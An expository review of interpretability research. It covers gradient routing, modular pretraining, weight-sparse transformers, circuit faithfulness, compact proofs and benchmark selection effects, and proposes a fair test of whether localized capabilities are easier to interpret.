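Gradient routing lets researchers decide in advance where in a network a skill will go. In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates how each weight affects the error on an example (the gradient) and adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. With gradient routing, researchers label some of the examples and block part of their gradient, so that those examples change only chosen weights. The whole network still contributes to the output.

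In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

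They then trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The entry promoted "California" most strongly, followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. Adding one number to the entry made the model write about California. This is a modest gain in interpretability, because people know what one entry represents without searching for a direction. Knowing this doesn't explain what determines when the model uses the entry.

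Cloud and colleagues call the spread to related words "absorption". Once a part of the network has learned from the labelled examples, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones, so the other parts have less to learn.

The separation was much less clean when they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a larger model. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the model also relied heavily on them for general text. The loss increase was larger on biology only after they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two biology examples, when the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web pages.

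### Confining biology to one head in 32

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the separation by also training the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. The researchers trained on a tenth of the other articles with the reserved weights switched off, and trained the whole network as usual on the rest.

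Deleting the reserved weights made the model worse at biology than models that had never trained on the articles labelled as biology, at the same level of general performance. This can happen because other articles also contain some biology, and absorption probably drew part of it into the reserved weights. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training. Confining biology took about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

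Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish leaked out of the reserved weights in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the network learned about as much Spanish from this text as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

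In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Labels on the training data determine which module learns from it, whereas in a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router chooses which experts to use. Users can later switch any module off.

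The compute ratio measures performance as the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio was 0.95 for topics whose module was on and 0.94 for all the general stories. It was 0.61 for stories about deadlines when their module was off. A model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65, so most of the remaining performance comes from general knowledge of language. With realistic subjects and labels on only half of the data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. The modules add at most 10% to the active parameters of the MLP layers.

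Training can therefore give a broad area of knowledge a known location with modest drawbacks, at least in models of this size. But these studies mainly measured how well the knowledge could be removed. Roland and colleagues' model has 800 million parameters, with 49 million in each subject's module, and they did not try to explain what a module's parameters compute. The module also works with the rest of the network, so explaining how the model answers a virology question would require understanding much more than the module.

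### Training with very few connections

To make models easier to understand, researchers at OpenAI limited how many connections they could have, without choosing where any skill should go (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of weights allowed over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

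The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

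The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels) and nine connections. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. A positive signal makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative one makes it close with a single mark.

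Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one square bracket or two, based on whether it is inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another compares the average with a threshold. This method is less reliable in longer text because extra tokens lower the average. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens they give only 0.025, less than the 0.05 that a single bracket gives among 20.

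Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with too many. Both predictions were correct. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. Correctly predicting failures on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than the size of a circuit.

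The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and they chose ones that looked simple. They were less sure about the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. Even in these models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Allowing fewer connections makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model better, but the researchers have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a comment on Leo Gao's announcement of the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry for a model's goals and principles,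 which presumably involves far more than two neurons.

One way to avoid this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary, dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with layers that translate activations between it and an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

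### Do the small circuits describe the model?

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with three tasks in English. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two tasks, but on the third only some did, and the difference was smaller. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

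Drori also looked for the circuit that completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the circuits it found were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

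Drori faults the search procedure, not sparse training. The objection weakens the claim about circuit size more than the explanation of bracket counting, because Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes the error on long lists. Drori also set unused nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights rather than circuits. They ablated a weight, collected the passages where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from". They then tested the rule on new text. A weight passed if keeping it only where the rule applied prevented at least 75% of the damage from ablating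 it everywhere, and keeping it only where the rule didn't apply prevented at most 25%. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights reliably passed.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, which makes them the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. About 2% of the sparse model's weights are nonzero, so roughly 200 of every 10,000 do anything, and 19 of those have a reliable rule. In the dense model, about 150 of every 10,000 weights have a reliable rule and the other 9,850 don't. Sparse training seems to help mainly by leaving far fewer weights to explain.

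This test measures a kind of understanding, since the rules predict where a change will have an effect. But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, a rule describes when a weight matters, not what the weight computes.

### Location or sparse connection?

Weight-sparse training both gives the model fewer connections and makes each skill depend on fewer parts. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* attributes the small, clean circuits to the sparse connections. If most weights are zero, few parts can interact, and none of the remaining interactions are interference between features that share neurons. On this view, where a circuit lies in the network makes no difference.

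Removing connections after training doesn't have the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned a transformer that classifies images. After losing 70% of its weights and being retrained, the model was only a few points less accurate, and a measure of how cleanly its weights divide into groups doubled from 0.27 to 0.54. But the circuits for recognizing particular classes, such as alligators, did not shrink. They contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned ones, and they overlapped as much as before.

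Zhang's pruned models kept 10% to 30% of their weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, so stronger pruning might have given a different result. The timing of the pruning may matter too, because a network that has already learned a tangled solution may keep it after pruning. Either way, a network can have sparser and more modular weights without having simpler circuits. Zhang also cites a study of image networks trained to form separate clusters of neurons. The networks' circuits were smaller, but the clusters were no more specialized for particular classes.

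Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue for building localization into a model's design, and even into its hardware. They start from simpler kinds of model that people already find easy to interpret, such as the generalized additive model, which computes

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Some models add up a separate function of each input, so one can study each input's contribution on its own. Adding terms that depend on two or more inputs makes the model more accurate on many problems but harder to interpret. Seet and colleagues call models without such terms localized, but these models are easy to understand because their inputs don't interact, regardless of where the functions are stored in a computer's memory.

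They also distinguish locating a function in the brain from understanding it, noting that doctors can change a person's behaviour by stimulating a particular part of the brain, although the brain's workings are hard to describe. They report no experiment of their own but cite brain-inspired modular training, which penalizes connections between neurons according to their length. It made small networks more modular and easier to interpret, with a slight loss of performance. That method also doesn't separate the two explanations, since it both reduces connections and brings the neurons that remain connected closer together.

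Finding small circuits may not require special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

To separate the effect of localization from that of sparse connections, researchers could train several models with the same small number of connections and similar performance, using gradient routing in half of them to confine a skill to one module. People would then study the skill in each model and predict its behaviour on new inputs. If their predictions were no better for the models with confined skills, localization would not explain why weight-sparse models are easier to understand.

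## What else could explain why some capabilities are easier to interpret?

Modular addition in a toy network is the best-explained capability so far, and it is localized in terms of frequencies. But it also has a short rule, the mathematics behind it already existed, the network is tiny, and researchers can test every possible input. Any of these, rather than localization, could be why it was easier to interpret. In the Sokoban network, the way plans line up with channels might also have helped.

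Some of these alternative explanations look weak on their own. The athlete study covered only 1,500 names and still failed, and half of the permutation networks remain unexplained although each has just 14,400 possible inputs. A complete list of inputs makes an explanation easier to check but not much easier to think of. Alignment with components isn't necessary for interpretation either, since each frequency in the modular addition network is spread over dozens of neurons.

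Knowing an algorithm for a task helps us interpret a network only if the network uses that algorithm. For example, the network that added modulo 113 didn't use the familiar method. The remaining possible explanations are the size of the network and the length of the shortest description of what it computes.

### A rule and a table

A 113-by-113 table filled with arbitrary answers from 0 to 112 takes about 87,000 bits to write down, because each of its 12,769 entries takes log₂ 113, or 6.82 bits. Any code would shorten fewer than one in 500 such tables by even ten bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. The table for addition modulo 113 is the same size, but one line describes it: add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113.

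The same layer can hold either a memorized table or a general rule. The modular addition network memorized its roughly 3,800 training sums long before it learned the rule, so the heads and neurons that later computed the rule first held a table of roughly 26,000 bits. Counting the components involved might not distinguish the two stages, even though only the rule has a short explanation.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to perform two skills, with a cue indicating which one to use. The first was to find a token earlier in the prompt and copy whatever followed it. The second was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized list that paired each token with another. In six trained models, ablation showed that the two skills relied on different groups of components, so both were localized. The copying rule can be stated in one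 sentence, while the list needs an entry for every token. They built these models to check a circuit-finding method and didn't measure how well anyone could explain either skill.

Description length has problems of its own as a predictor. The relevant length is that of the network's procedure, which can differ from that of the task. Addition has a short description, for example, but a language model may perform it with a long list of heuristics. There is also no way to compute the shortest description in general. A table produced by an encryption program looks arbitrary even though the program is short, so failing to find a short description doesn't show that none exists. Finally, a long table isn't necessarily hard to interpret, as the hand-built layers that store facts show.

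### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A compact proof gives a more objective measure of how much an explanation compresses. As Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input. That proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is very long. Someone who understands the network should be able to write a shorter proof by skipping most of the cases.

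They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. If the two largest inputs are 20 and 22, for instance, 22 gets about 12 times as much attention as 20 and usually determines the answer. The table shows three of the 102 proof strategies they tried.

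| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group inputs and check the worst case in each group | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the network's structure. If this kind of transformer is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, which makes it safe to treat all sufficiently small numbers together. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the values that do the most harm.

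Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but a better explanation improved the trade-off. The third proof uses an algebraic step that works because some parts of the network barely vary. Without that step, it would guarantee only 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

Comparing these networks also holds size and location constant, because each has the same single head. Some of the proofs approximate the head's 64-by-64 grid of attention scores with a single pattern, which takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Gross and colleagues could guarantee higher accuracy for networks whose grids matched one pattern more closely. For the proofs with the clearest trend, the closeness of the match explained 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy. This favours description length over localization, though part of the relationship is built in, since those proofs rely on the approximation.

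The main obstacle is noise. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1, the worst case. This allowance grows as errors pass from one part of the network to the next, so the proof can end up guaranteeing nothing even when the explanation is nearly right. A low score may therefore mean only that the leftover errors have no usable structure.

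Researchers have made limited progress since 2024. Wu and colleagues' proof for permutation networks ran three times as fast as checking every input. They also cite work by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues that bounds the error of a modular addition network in linear time, so the computation grows only in proportion to the problem's size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits in vision models and prove that each circuit agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs.

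Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits on how much a sparse autoencoder or similar stand-in can differ from the language model layer it represents. They worked one layer at a time because current verification programs cannot handle a full model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But they can't yet settle the question for planning or honesty, because they require a formal definition of correct behaviour. That definition is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but very hard to write for honesty.

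### Many circuits for one behaviour

Measuring how localized a capability is usually means finding its circuit and counting the parts, which assumes that the capability has a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a".

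They found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, which assign a logical step to every neuron. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network's internal states behaved as the algorithm required. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. This is some of the most direct evidence that a network's size affects how hard it is to interpret, independently of the task. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions.

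XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs, so a great many explanations can fit them all. A richer task would rule out more of these explanations, but the problem can persist in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Makou and colleagues found a milder version in language models. They searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for circuits that perform a copying task much like induction, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, even between repeated searches with the same kind of words. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their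 performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation and that the search picks one of many equivalent versions.

If so, the model may use a single mechanism in more than one location. The circuits for rare words were systematically larger, so someone comparing circuit sizes would have judged the copying of rare words to be less localized, even though the model seems to copy all words in the same way.

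The testing method can also mislead. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections the search did not select. In this study, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Comparing circuits across tasks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which lets researchers compare circuits for several tasks in the same model. For each method of finding circuits, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer each circuit reproduces. The score is the average distance from full reproduction across all sizes, so zero is best. If circuits of nearly every size reproduced 90%, the score would be about 0.1. The table gives the best score any method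 achieved.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name (Mary or John) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | not tested |
| Multiple choice with the answer in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Easy science questions | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Harder science questions | 0.18 | not tested |
| Random circuits | 0.74–0.75 | 0.68–0.69 |

In Llama, the two tasks with almost perfect scores are the two that Mueller and colleagues included because researchers had already studied them extensively. They chose the others because researchers had not studied them extensively. The two familiar tasks may score well because researchers had picked tasks with clean circuits, or because they had developed their methods on these tasks. In Gemma, however, easy science questions score nearly as well as names, so the pattern may be specific to Llama.

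The scores also depend on the tools. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition that used the benchmark, reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. A task that looks distributed now may look more localized with better search methods.

A good circuit score doesn't mean that anyone understands how the model does the task. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues tested the idea that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then copies the answer from there. They found evidence for this in many layers. But the account treats the first step as a "lookup table", so it doesn't explain how the model uses scientific knowledge to find the right answer to a science question.

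### How the choice of tasks creates a pattern

Localized capabilities could seem easier to interpret just because researchers try to interpret more of them. For example, researchers might try to explain 40 localized capabilities and only four distributed ones because the localized ones look easier. If they succeed half the time with each kind and publish only their successes, readers will see 20 explanations of localized capabilities and two of distributed ones.

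Researchers do choose tasks that are easier to analyze, usually for good reasons. Gross and colleagues gave their networks four numbers because that was the longest input they could check exhaustively. Wu and colleagues write that toy algorithmic tasks are more tractable because they have complete mathematical descriptions. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds that research is limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks, and warns that cherry-picked results can't show that anyone understands a neuron.

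These choices also make the rival predictors correlated. A typical success has most of them at once, so researchers can't identify which one was responsible by collecting more successes of the same kind. Published failures are more informative, and the athlete study is valuable partly because Google DeepMind reported in detail what it couldn't explain.

### A fair test

A test that avoids these problems could work as follows:

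1. Researchers choose one model and draw perhaps 60 tasks at random from a long list before anyone looks inside it. They publish the result for every task.
2. One team scores how localized each task is, using the same kinds of unit throughout and ablating units together as well as singly to catch backups.
3. Other teams, who don't know those scores, each get a fixed amount of time to explain a task. Their score is how much the explanation improves people's predictions about new inputs and about the effects of changes to the model.
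4. The researchers compare localized and distributed tasks whose mechanisms have descriptions of similar length.

Using one model holds model size constant. The researchers could measure how much it helps to know an algorithm by giving half of the teams a textbook account of ways to do the task.

Description length is the hardest explanation to control for, because nobody knows how long a mechanism's description is before they find the mechanism. Researchers could partly control for it by training small networks on made-up tasks, such as random tables of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 entries and a few simple rules, and using gradient routing to confine half of these skills to one module. If localization matters, the confined tables should be easier to interpret than unconfined tables of the same length. If only description length matters, short tables and simple rules should be easier to interpret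 wherever the network stores them.

Nobody seems to have run such a test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) came closest to completing the localization half of it. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in each of five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects, first among attention heads and whole MLP layers and then among MLP neurons. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

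| Units | Share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

With large units, each task has a stable circuit, but the circuits are nearly interchangeable. Addition was the exception: removing the components unique to its circuit reduced its accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% for the other tasks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks but cover little of what happens on any one example. A fair test would have to fix the unit in advance or report results for both, because the choice determines whether most of these tasks count as having their own location.

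It would also have to use more than one search method, because changing the method can alter the circuit more than changing the task does. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting sets of heads and MLP layers had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. The circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

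The explanation half is harder to score. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". One way around this is to measure what people can do with an explanation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) did this for features from six vision models, using 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature, with the active regions marked. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described what the feature represents.

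The study also shows that such a score can easily be misleading. An older test asked participants which of two new images activates a feature. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative example images with nearly uninformative ones, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. With the informative images, the first model had seemed more interpretable, at 83% compared with 80%, but subtracting these baselines reversed the order.

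Across the six models, the locality of the features predicted how interpretable they were, but performance on standard vision tasks didn't. The rank correlations with locality were 0.91 for the clicks and 0.99 for how well the descriptions matched the images. Locality here means that a feature is active in a small region of the image, not that it depends on a small part of the network, so these correlations don't test the localization hypothesis. A feature confined to a dog's ear is easier to point to than one spread over the whole scene. The participants were also interpreting single features, not the mechanisms that produce or use them, and six models are very few for a correlation.

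A fair test should measure how well people perform, as the study did, rather than ask for their opinions. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model from Meta, but those features came last of the six in the clicking test.
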